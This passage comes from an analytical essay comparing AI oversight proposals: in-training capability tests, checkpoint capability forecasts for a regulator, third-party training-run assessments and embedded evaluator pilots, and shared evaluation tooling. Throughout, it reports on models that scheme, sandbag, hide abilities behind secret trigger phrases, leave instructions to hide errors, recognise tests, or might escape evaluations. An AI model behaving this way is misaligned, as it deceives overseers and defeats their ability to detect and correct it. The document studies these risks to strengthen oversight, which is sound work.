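Hillebrandt suggests using the best model already available as the tester. The procedure would resemble ALBA, a scheme by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which trusted systems help to oversee the training of slightly more capable ones. A model can mark thousands of answers in an hour, and Chandak and colleagues found that even a small one marked mathematics answers accurately when it had reference answers. But when the new model is stronger than the tester and there is no reference answer, the tester may mark a correct answer as wrong or miss a flaw in a plausible one. Using a model as the tester is safest where software can check the result, for example by running a program. The best available model usually belongs to one company, so its competitors would have to submit their unfinished models' answers to a rival's system.

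Hillebrandt also wants free software that runs these checks on cloud providers' servers and warns anyone training a model. Governments would either require everyone to use it or have regulators run the tests. The software would help a small developer that rents its GPUs and has no testing team. But a company that owns its data centre could alter the software or give it a weaker model to test. Salvador recalls that Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests.

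*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to make this sort of cheating harder. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to keep a record of the training run. Inspectors could then check whether training as recorded produces the saved weights. In principle, this would let a government enforce a limit on benchmark scores without seeing the company's data or model. However, the design still has unsolved technical problems, and it would reveal a violation some time afterwards rather than stop a run in progress.

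The post's only statement about funding and enforcement is that "we should … subsidize and enforce such tests". It doesn't specify who would pay for the tests, which agency would enforce them or what the penalty would be.

### The ceiling of 10²⁶ operations

Hillebrandt would also forbid any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. He chose this number because scaling trends suggested that models trained with that much computation might beat the best human scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

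Developers passed the ceiling 18 months later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above it. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The largest known run in its estimates is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the ceiling. Many of these figures are rough. For example, Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but calls that estimate "speculative" and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so newer runs may well be larger.

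The ceiling also fits badly with the rest of the post. If algorithms become twice as efficient every nine months, a run of 10²⁶ operations three years later is equivalent to one of 1.6 × 10²⁷ at the old efficiency. A fixed limit on compute would therefore permit increasingly capable models, which is the weakness Hillebrandt's tests are supposed to correct. A limit that fell each year would solve this in theory, but someone would have to measure algorithmic progress accurately enough to set it by law.

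### Forecasts that a regulator can check

Salvador modelled his plan on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Oversight would begin at 10²⁶ operations, and a company planning a larger training run would need a permit from a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, before it started. The application would describe the model, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It would also include what Salvador calls checkpoint capability estimates, which he presents as a new idea.

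In these estimates, the company predicts how the model will score on benchmarks at various checkpoints, with a margin of error for each prediction. It must support the predictions with evidence such as scaling trends or results from earlier models. A board of officials and independent experts reviews the predictions, and the predicted abilities determine how much security the run needs. The company then tests the checkpoints during training, using methods such as fine-tuning to bring out what each one can do. Salvador suggests running the cheapest tests very often and the full set at longer, regular intervals.

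An example shows how this differs from a fixed danger level. A company plans a 100-day training run and predicts the share of tasks its model will complete in a test of cyberattack skills. The agency requires much stronger security for any model that can complete half of those tasks.

| Training complete | Original prediction | Accepted range | Result | Revised prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 5–15% | 10% | |
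| 50% | 20% | 14–26% | 31% | |
| 75% | 28% | 21–35% | | 52% |
| 100% | 35% | 27–43% | | 73% |

Halfway through the run, the model completes 31% of the tasks. This is above the accepted range, so the company has to revise its predictions. A rule based only on high scores would not apply, because 31% is far below the danger level. The score rose by 21 points in the second quarter of the run, and if it keeps rising at that rate, the model will pass 50% within the next 25 days. The agency can require better security before then, and it can pause the run if it would not have approved a model with the new predictions.

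A different model might score 60% at the halfway point without triggering a review, if the company had predicted that score and already had the necessary security in place. An unexpectedly low score does trigger a review. If the model in the table had completed only 8% of the tasks, the test might be faulty or the elicitation poor. The model might also be deliberately underperforming, which Hillebrandt mentions as another possible cause of a sudden change in scores.

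Salvador doesn't expect companies to explain every surprise, because nobody understands the models well enough. A company could regain the board's confidence by making correct predictions from then on, or by showing that the new ability isn't very concerning. A forced pause would be for extreme cases, such as a model that matches the best existing models a third of the way through training and is still expected to improve a lot.

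Chance will produce some surprises under this system too. If each accepted range has a 95% chance of containing the result, about 50 of every 1,000 results will fall outside their ranges even when the predictions are as good as possible. These surprises do less harm than under Hillebrandt's rule because they lead to a new prediction rather than an immediate stop. The agency would still need a rule for telling stray results from a real change in the trend, and the obvious one is to repeat the test.

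### Company tests or government tests

Salvador says that regulators could use checkpoint estimates in systems ranging from one the company runs alone to one the regulator runs. His own plan is between the two: the company does the tests and inspectors visit regularly.

If the company does all the testing itself, the government needs few experts and the weights don't have to be moved. But the company can keep a result inside the accepted range by putting less effort into elicitation. Salvador also worries that a company might skip some evaluations and test only at major checkpoints if frequent tests were costly. He thinks inspections might catch this but isn't sure.

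If the agency does everything itself, it needs access to the checkpoints and people who know how to test them. The Federal Aviation Administration has more than 1,400 staff for certifying aircraft, while only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government. Salvador hopes the agency will need fewer people because he expects no more than a few projects a year. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above the threshold will rise from 30 to 200 in three years, or more than 50 new ones a year, which makes his expectation doubtful.

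The agency could instead repeat a secret sample of the company's tests, which would be cheaper and is what Salvador recommends for evaluations before release. If the company falsified 10 of 1,000 results and the agency repeated 100 tests chosen at random, the agency would have about a 65% chance of checking at least one false result. That might deter a company that also needs the agency's approval for its next model. Repeating tests works only if the agency's elicitation is at least as good as the company's, because otherwise a deliberately weak result would look correct.

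### Can anyone predict well enough?

The most serious objection to Salvador's plan is that companies may be unable to make useful predictions. Shavit wrote in 2023 that scaling trends could not yet reliably predict what models would be able to do. If a company's 20 tests behaved like the cases Lourie, Hu and Cho examined, only about eight would have a simple trend to extrapolate. Salvador acknowledges that the methods he cites may miss abilities that appear suddenly, and calls for research into how reliable checkpoint estimates are.

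The system can still be useful when predictions are poor, because a company that is repeatedly surprised by its own model has shown that it doesn't understand what it is building, and a regulator ought to know that. But if every company is surprised in every run, the regulator can no longer use the reviews to tell dangerous runs from ordinary ones. The first approval would also rest on very little evidence. Predicting only as far as the next checkpoint would be easier, and a company could do it throughout training, but the company would have less time to improve security.

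Uncertainty also gives companies an excuse to be vague. A prediction that the model will complete between 0% and 80% of the tasks is almost impossible to get wrong. Salvador would accept wide ranges for very new types of model but wants companies to narrow them during training. He also argues that companies have good reasons to be accurate, because they would pay for unnecessary security if they overestimated the model and risk a pause if they underestimated it. These reasons discourage wide ranges only if the agency bases its security requirements on the top of the range, so that a company predicting 0% to 80% would have to protect its model as if it could complete 80% of the tasks.

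A regulator could also score the predictions. Statisticians have a standard formula for a range from l to u that should contain the result 95% of the time:

penalty = (u − l) + 40 · d,

where d is the number of points by which the result falls outside the range. The range from 14% to 26% costs 12 points if it contains the result. If the result is 31%, it costs 12 + 40 · 5 = 212. The range from 0% to 80% costs 80 every time. A company gets the lowest average penalty by giving the range it actually believes in. The agency could review companies with good records more quickly, which would reward honest predictions without any extra tests.

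Hillebrandt's proposal depends less on the company's predictions, but it measures jumps from a trend, so it has the same trouble with abilities that have never followed one. It also doesn't require any company or agency to defend the trend in advance.

### Delay, secrecy and rivals

Approvals and stops can delay training, but the tests need not, because they run on copies of the model. A company whose GPUs stood idle while it waited for a permit would lose a lot of money, though it could avoid most of this loss by applying early or using the GPUs for something else. Salvador considers delay one of the hardest problems with his plan, but expects reviews to get faster with experience. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months would be far too long for AI, because he estimates that companies release a new generation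 of models every one to two years.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for Salvador's plan than for Hillebrandt's, because the agency would know each model's design, training data and expected performance months before release. Competitors and foreign governments would badly want that information. Salvador recommends strict controls on access and a waiting period before officials can join an AI company. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a company may cut its own safety work to catch up if it learns how well a rival is doing. They suggest that developers tell each other about dangerous abilities only when a model passes a high threshold. An agency could follow the same principle when it publishes results, and keep the company's predictions confidential.

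Neither proposal would cover everyone. Developers in other countries could ignore an American rule, and better algorithms would gradually allow training runs below the threshold to produce models with dangerous abilities. Salvador cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at 10²⁶ operations would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The agency would have to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, but raise it to keep its workload manageable. Heim and Koessler describe the same dilemma and suggest combining compute with other measures as it becomes a worse guide to risk.

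Shavit's chip records could let countries check each other's large training runs, much as inspectors check nuclear facilities. But by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and the method does not cover small runs. Until such a method works, a government that makes tests compulsory has to accept that some rivals will not run them. Automated tests alone would reduce its companies' lead very little. Long or frequent pauses could reduce it much more, which is a strong reason to confirm an alarm before stopping a run.

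## Apollo Research's proposal for outside assessment of training runs

Hillebrandt and Salvador want governments to require developers to test models during training, while Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine the training itself. Alex Meinke proposed in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that independent assessors analyse the post-training behind each new frontier model. They would look at intermediate checkpoints, training data, the model's attempts at its training tasks, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo Research presents the proposal on its website as its own position and intends to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard practice.

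### Signs that may fade before release

Meinke is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. He argues that a scheming model can pass tests of the finished version only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave unnoticed, and if researchers understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other situations.

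Meinke thinks both conditions are more likely at the end of post-training. A model that has only just begun to exploit its graders probably has to work out how in its written reasoning, where people can read it, and it will sometimes misjudge whether anyone is watching. Further training penalises the visible mistakes, shortens the reasoning and makes its wording more agreeable, but may not remove the aim. Though very uncertain, Meinke puts the chance at more than about 50% that scheming, if it arises, will be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect afterwards. He thinks the concern would disappear if researchers learned to recognise scheming reliably from a model's internal states.

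The evidence that worrying signs appear during training is stronger than the evidence that they later fade. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for suspicious or artificial content grew stronger over training. When researchers suppressed these signals, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. But a final test can find a tendency that keeps growing until training ends.

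As evidence that signs of test awareness can fade during training, Meinke points out that GPT-5.6 mentioned being in a test less often than GPT-5.5 did in Apollo's trials. The newer model may recognise tests so easily that it no longer needs to say so. That is plausible, but the comparison is between two finished models, and only a series of checkpoints from one run could show a sign fading.

The tests may also be unreliable. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports a critique by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that many scheming tests rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. Testing at many checkpoints could increase the reliance on anecdotes, because someone who reads thousands of transcripts from 20 checkpoints will almost certainly find an alarming passage. Checkpoints do help with the lack of controls, since an assessor can run the same test just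 before and just after a change in the training data.

### Does the argument apply to abilities?

Meinke's argument is mainly about what a model tends to do. It applies only partly to what a model can do, because an ability gained during training usually remains in the finished model, where testers can look for it. He accepts that the training history doesn't matter when a property is easy to bring out. For example, an early checkpoint that used slurs is irrelevant to safety if the released model does not use them. For most dangerous abilities, then, the only reason to test checkpoints is to get an earlier warning.

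There are exceptions. Safety training can hide an ability, so developers already test checkpoints from before that training, and Meinke counts these tests as a form of training-run assessment. A developer could also train a model to do badly at certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, perhaps to avoid a regulator's attention. Someone testing the finished model would have to guess the phrase, but an inspector could find it in the training data. Meinke is less confident that examining the run would expose a model that underperforms on its own initiative.

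A sufficiently dangerous model might also be unsafe to test, for instance because it could break out during the evaluation. Testing weaker checkpoints first is therefore safer, both for abilities and for tendencies. The proposal only starts at post-training, because Meinke considers scheming unlikely to arise earlier. Dangerous knowledge can arise during pre-training, so a programme of ability tests should also cover that stage.

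### Levels of access

How much an assessor can learn depends on what the developer is willing to show. Meinke distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a sentence or two, such as a detail of an algorithm. A developer can protect the first kind by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Technical controls can't protect the second kind once an assessor has learned it, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

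Checkpoint evaluations expose the least to the outside assessor. In the simplest version, the assessor sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the transcripts. In the stronger version, the assessor queries the checkpoints directly and can follow up a strange answer with new questions. Both can show when a tendency appears and whether it fades, if the checkpoints are close enough together. If a sign of the tendency is visible for only a tenth of post-training, five evenly spaced checkpoints have a 50% chance of including one from that period, and ten are certain to include one.

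Rare behaviour requires many transcripts from each checkpoint. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each attempt, an assessor needs about

n = 3/p

attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a realistic value for p. OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming, and its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. At the lower rate, an assessor needs about 750 attempts. If each takes 10,000 tokens, testing 20 checkpoints takes 150 million tokens, or about 0.04% of the compute for a reinforcement-learning stage in which the model writes 100 billion. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from the model's growing ability to recognise tests. Results from checkpoints along the way could help to show whether the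 two changed together.

Competitors could use large numbers of raw reasoning transcripts to train their own models, so the developer has good reason to limit how many it shares. If it runs the tests itself, it has to run an outsider's code on its systems, so Meinke suggests having AI agents scan the code first. The assessor also takes a risk, because the developer sees the tests and could leave out a checkpoint with unfavorable results. Naming the checkpoints in advance, for example every 500th step, and requiring all the transcripts would make omissions harder.

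Data inspections can show why a tendency arose. The assessor might see, in increasing order of sensitivity, the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, the tasks and graders used for reinforcement learning, and the model's recorded attempts with their rewards. A checkpoint test can show that a model games an artificial test, but only these records show whether training rewarded it for doing so. The cause also affects how hard the problem is to fix. Replacing one faulty data set is fairly easy, but removing a slight pressure across hundreds of tasks is much harder. Meinke says that developers' staff tend to believe most problems have simple local causes, and he worries that they have an incentive to reach that conclusion.

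The assessor needs to know how the developer's training algorithm works to make sense of the recorded attempts, and that kind of secret can be short enough to state in a sentence. Meinke therefore suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also run the assessor's grading instructions on the data and return only the scores, perhaps with a few examples. This protects the data well but weakens the inspection. Suppose the grader scans 200,000 attempts and the developer hands over the 500 with the highest scores. The assessor can count the false alarms among them but cannot tell what the grader missed. If another 300 attempts, chosen at random from the rest, contain no misbehaviour, the true rate among the rest is probably below 1%, which could still mean almost 2,000 attempts.

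In a process review, the developer shares a log of its decisions during the run. If a model begins to cheat a grader, for example, engineers can repair the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or they can add training examples to overwrite the habit. Each response may be reasonable, but many rounds of them can select a model that only looks safe, which is the danger Shevlane and colleagues identified. Suppose a flawed method always produces a scheming model, a test catches each one 90% of the time, and every fix changes only the model's appearance. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

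1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Someone who saw only the last result would assume a 10% chance that the test had missed a scheming model. The log corrects this impression, and Meinke expects that sharing it would expose fewer secrets than sharing the training data, especially if parts were redacted. He considers interpreting the log an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how many such interventions are too many. The assessor also needs a way to check that the log is complete, such as comparing it with the saved checkpoints.

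### Can assessors work without delaying the release?

Testing a finished model delays its release. Meinke expects assessments of training runs to avoid this delay, because assessors can work while training continues. This is true for most of the run, but not the end. If post-training lasts 60 days and each checkpoint takes two weeks to assess, the results for the first 46 days are ready when training finishes, and the last results arrive two weeks later. That adds no delay for a company that then spends 20 business days on a full assessment under the European code, but a company that uses the model internally as soon as training ends would be doing so before the assessors have finished. Anthropic's trial 14-day wait before building on a new leading model would give them just enough time.

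Continuing to train during an assessment also costs much less than pausing for each result, if bad results are rare. A two-week pause in the $50 million run considered earlier would waste $7 million. If training continues, the developer loses that sum only when the result is bad enough for it to discard the two weeks' training. If one assessment in 20 has such a result, the average loss is $350,000 per assessment. The risk is that the model keeps changing before the result arrives, and two weeks is far too long to wait if it is already trying to escape its test environment.

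Meinke's proposal doesn't include a rule for stopping a run. He suggests that early assessments should probably not be tied to the release schedule, since their main value is building expertise. That is sensible while the methods are immature, but it also makes the promise of no delay easy to keep, because nobody has to wait for the results or act on them.

For an assessment to protect people, the response to a worrying result needs to be agreed before the run starts. It would be better to keep the checkpoint, repeat the test, look for the cause in the data, and restart from before the tendency appeared than to train on better-looking examples until the sign of it disappears. Training the sign away would be the worst response, because it may remove the evidence and leave the cause. Restarting will be harder for the developer to accept the more training it would have to discard. OpenAI's proposed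 safety documentation for continuing a reinforcement-learning run would be a natural place to require the developer to respond to the assessor's findings.

### Why outsiders?

Meinke concedes that developers already investigate their own training runs and know them far better than any outsider could, but argues that they look mainly for faults that make a model less capable or less pleasant to use. A model's well-hidden aim causes neither kind of fault, so teams in a hurry have little commercial reason to search for it. Even if developers searched thoroughly, outsiders would have no good reason to believe their findings, because the evidence consists of trade secrets. An independent assessor can examine the secrets and publish only the conclusion. Assessors who work with several developers can also develop specialised knowledge that no single company would pay for.

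Developers can object that few outsiders are qualified to do this work. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a young field with few qualified organisations and no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company asked outsiders only to review the methods and evidence of some large worst-case experiments, because running them independently would have required infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major developers. This is a good reason for the developer to supply the computing and the engineers, but a weaker one for it to choose the tests. If the developer runs the checkpoint evaluations, an outsider can choose the tests without having its own data centre.

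Secrecy is a more serious obstacle because it conflicts with pooling expertise. An assessor who moves between companies learns more about scheming but also learns more of their secrets. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for controlled access to models' internals and to records of where their training data came from, but notes that there are no generally recognised standards for providing such access securely.

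### The pledges and the first pilots

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outsiders much wider access. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

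Anthropic took in six METR employees in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is the top level of a three-level scheme. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

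Anthropic generally withholds details of its models' architecture even from METR, because the evaluators may also work for competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's team also can't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions protect Anthropic but limit the pooling of expertise that Meinke hopes for.

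OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run in the first phase |
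| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's pilot comes closest to Meinke's proposal. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team has all three levels of access. It can query intermediate checkpoints, inspect relevant training data and recorded attempts with their rewards, and read records of OpenAI's interventions. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions.

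This is a substantial concession, since OpenAI has no legal obligation to make it, but it gives Apollo much less access than an employee has. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restrictions matter most for a process review, because engineers may discuss the real reasons for a decision without ever entering them in the official record.

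thezvi welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge, partly because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Of the two companies, Anthropic has come closer to its promise, since METR's remit there includes safety practices and incidents.

Staffing is a constraint at both companies. Apollo's six people have 24 person-months to examine four broad claims. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His objection is a good reason to treat a report that finds no problems as covering only what the team had time to read. It applies less to a narrow study of one run, where six people could examine the most suspicious checkpoints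 in detail.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that American legislation should include embedded evaluators. The experience at OpenAI suggests that such a law would have to define what employee-like access includes, such as checkpoints, training records and staff. Otherwise, each company would negotiate its own version.

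## Shared tools, common protocols and who pays

The METR and Apollo teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI are small, so rebuilding software or repairing a faulty benchmark leaves them less time to test checkpoints. The companies' own testers have the same problem. Much of this work needs to be done only once if other teams can reuse it.

Testers can share questions, the software that runs them, formats for reporting scores, results, and baselines (scores to compare with, such as those of human experts or an earlier model). Any number of teams can use the same software or reporting format without making it less useful, but questions become less informative when developers train models on them or adjust models to do well on them.

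### Inspect and its library of tests

In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, free software that it uses to run many of its own tests of leading models, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions, a "solver" that determines how the model tackles each one, and a "scorer" that marks the result. UK AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, lists ready-made components for writing prompts, using tools, holding conversations and having a second model grade the answers. UK AISI also supplies more than 200 complete tests.

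This saves outside testers a lot of work. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months before switching to it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the organisation expected UK AISI to add features, such as secure sandboxes for agents, that Apollo would have needed months to build.

Inspect can test an unfinished model if the developer runs the checkpoint on a server that accepts prompts. A test written for chat models will still work badly on a base model, but a developer could extend Inspect with a solver that lays out an agent's work as a document, as Qin and colleagues did. Inspect standardises how a test runs, but not which checkpoints to test or how much elicitation is enough. Ai2's olmo-eval suits routine work during training better, because Ai2 designed it to compare successive checkpoints.

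Shared tests also need maintenance. *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding request from Arcadia Impact, which maintains the test library of that name, describes complaints from staff at UK AISI and its American counterpart that some tests crashed and others failed silently, for example by giving credit to a model that had cheated. Each team therefore repeated the same checks before trusting a score. An update to a Hugging Face library stopped some tests from working, and other updates can change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing.

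A silent software change is worse than a crash for someone comparing checkpoints, because it looks like a change in the model. Ai2 reduced this risk by staying on one version of the software that runs the model. If an update is unavoidable, the tester should rerun an old checkpoint on the new version to see whether the score changes.

### Protocols written for finished models

Evaluators who share software still have to decide how to design a test and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. The main international guidance on these decisions is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. It wrote the guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

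The network advises testers to score every model by the same rules but allows them to vary the prompts when measuring each model's best performance. It recommends dividing a benchmark's questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70% to 80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It also advises testers to start with small runs, keep full records, and read transcripts for signs of cheating. UK AISI reported in a July 2026 entry on its *Blog* that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyberattack skills.

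The American equivalent is a draft called AI 800-2, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is meant for readers including technical staff at AI developers and outside evaluators. The network based much of its own advice on it, including the principles that results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and testers should weigh thoroughness against cost.

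| | What it standardises | What it leaves out | Unfinished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | How software runs a test and records the result | Choice of tests, their timing, the level of elicitation | Works on any checkpoint that can answer prompts |
| The network's guidance | Choosing, running and debugging automated tests | Building tests, interpreting results, agents, human uplift trials | Not mentioned |
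| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Setting objectives, running automated benchmarks, analysing and reporting results | Other types of evaluation, which CAISI plans to cover later | Neither mentioned nor excluded in NIST's announcement |

The network defines elicitation as work on a model "after it has been trained", so it clearly had finished models in mind. Most of its advice also applies to checkpoints, but some needs adapting. For example, the network suggests detecting faults in the set-up by comparing results with the developer's published scores. A new checkpoint has no published scores, so the tester would have to try the set-up on an older model first.

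Dividing the questions in a 500-question benchmark also leaves only 100 to 150 for the final score. If the model gets half of them right, the standard error is 4 to 5 percentage points, which is too large for comparing neighbouring checkpoints. A developer could improve the prompts on a few early checkpoints and then keep them fixed, but the final set will no longer be held out if engineers see its score a hundred times and adjust the training in response.

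Real use is hard to define for a model that is not yet meant to be used. The relevant conditions for a dangerous-capability evaluation are those that someone who stole the model's weights would have. When a test is used to steer training, keeping its conditions the same matters more than matching real use.

The network also leaves open whether versions of a test that need less computing count as good practice. This is the main question about likelihood tests and probes, so a developer cannot cite the guidance to show that either is an adequate substitute. UK AISI's optstop, a tool listed on the institute's blog, takes a more cautious approach, continuing a test where the result is uncertain and stopping once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

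### What a checkpoint's record should contain

Shared results are useful only if readers can tell how testers got them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of these results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the maximum length of an answer. Developers were worse than outsiders at reporting these settings. Where both had reported the same result, developers gave none of the settings and outsiders gave 16.6%.

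For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Those cases are a small and probably unusual part of the collection, but they suggest that copying another organisation's score as a baseline is risky.

Reuel and colleagues' software traces each score to its origin. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version of the benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The software also has to recognise that "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" can refer to the same model. Checkpoints would make this problem much larger, since a single Pythia model has 154 of them.

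A checkpoint's record should include the name of the run and the training step. It should also state whether the developer lowered the learning rate or merged weights before the test, because both can raise the score. If the question format changes during training, the tester should test a few checkpoints in both formats so that readers can relate the two series of scores. A developer that wants to keep the weights secret could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from them, which would let an inspector confirm later which checkpoint was tested.

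The record should also describe the model's safeguards. Otherwise, a reader could mistake newly trained refusals for a loss of knowledge between two checkpoints. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and used terms such as "low-refusal" without defining them. Bowen and colleagues want companies to test a version that never refuses. They note that if the developer teaches usefulness and refusal together, such a version may never exist during training, and the developer would have to make one specially.

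### Why questions wear out

Publishing a test lets anyone check and reuse it, but copies can end up in training data, as Ai2 found when it searched its midtraining collections. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. That protects them from web crawlers, but not from a developer that runs the test on its own machines and can record every question.

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026. Developers submit a model, and NIST tests it on data they can't see. NIST's *FAQs* state that any model that fits the programme's software interface and meets its criteria may take part, which seems to allow checkpoints. But NIST publishes the results, which few companies would want halfway through a training run. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first phase will accept only a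 limited number of outside models. The initial subjects are quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, so for now the programme is mainly an example of how someone could test for dangerous abilities using secret questions.

Those tests also need secrecy because a detailed question about making a biological weapon may itself be hazardous. It can show an attacker which steps matter. A public institute could keep such questions and let selected testers use them, but then fewer people can find mistakes in them. Sending weights to the institute at every trigger point gives thieves more chances to steal them. The alternative is to send the questions to the developer, which gradually uses them up. If each checkpoint gets 100 new questions, a secret pool of 2,000 lasts for 20 checkpoints.

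Repeated use of the same questions distorts scores even when none of them leak. If a developer compares 80 equally good data mixtures and each score has a standard error of one point, luck will make the top score about 2.4 points too high on average. A fresh set of questions, like the benchmarks that Ai2 held back, removes this error.

A developer can also make a model better at a type of test without showing it the questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer material to pre-training and choosing training data according to benchmark scores. The researchers regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

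To measure the effect, they compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices more often. They fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is the score, C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same relevant examples, and the advantage fell to half a point on both tests.

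A second experiment addresses the concern that fine-tuning hides real differences in ability, and it makes the researchers' explanation more convincing. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the relevant tasks, and the copies then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the originals. After both groups had the same further training, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test. Newer models were also no better than older ones on ARC and HellaSwag in the unlettered format but clearly better when the options had letters, which suggests that they had learned the format rather than memorised the answers.

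The remedy is therefore equal preparation, which means fine-tuning a copy of each model on the same examples before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured how far pairs of benchmarks agreed about the ranking of models with Kendall's τ,

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

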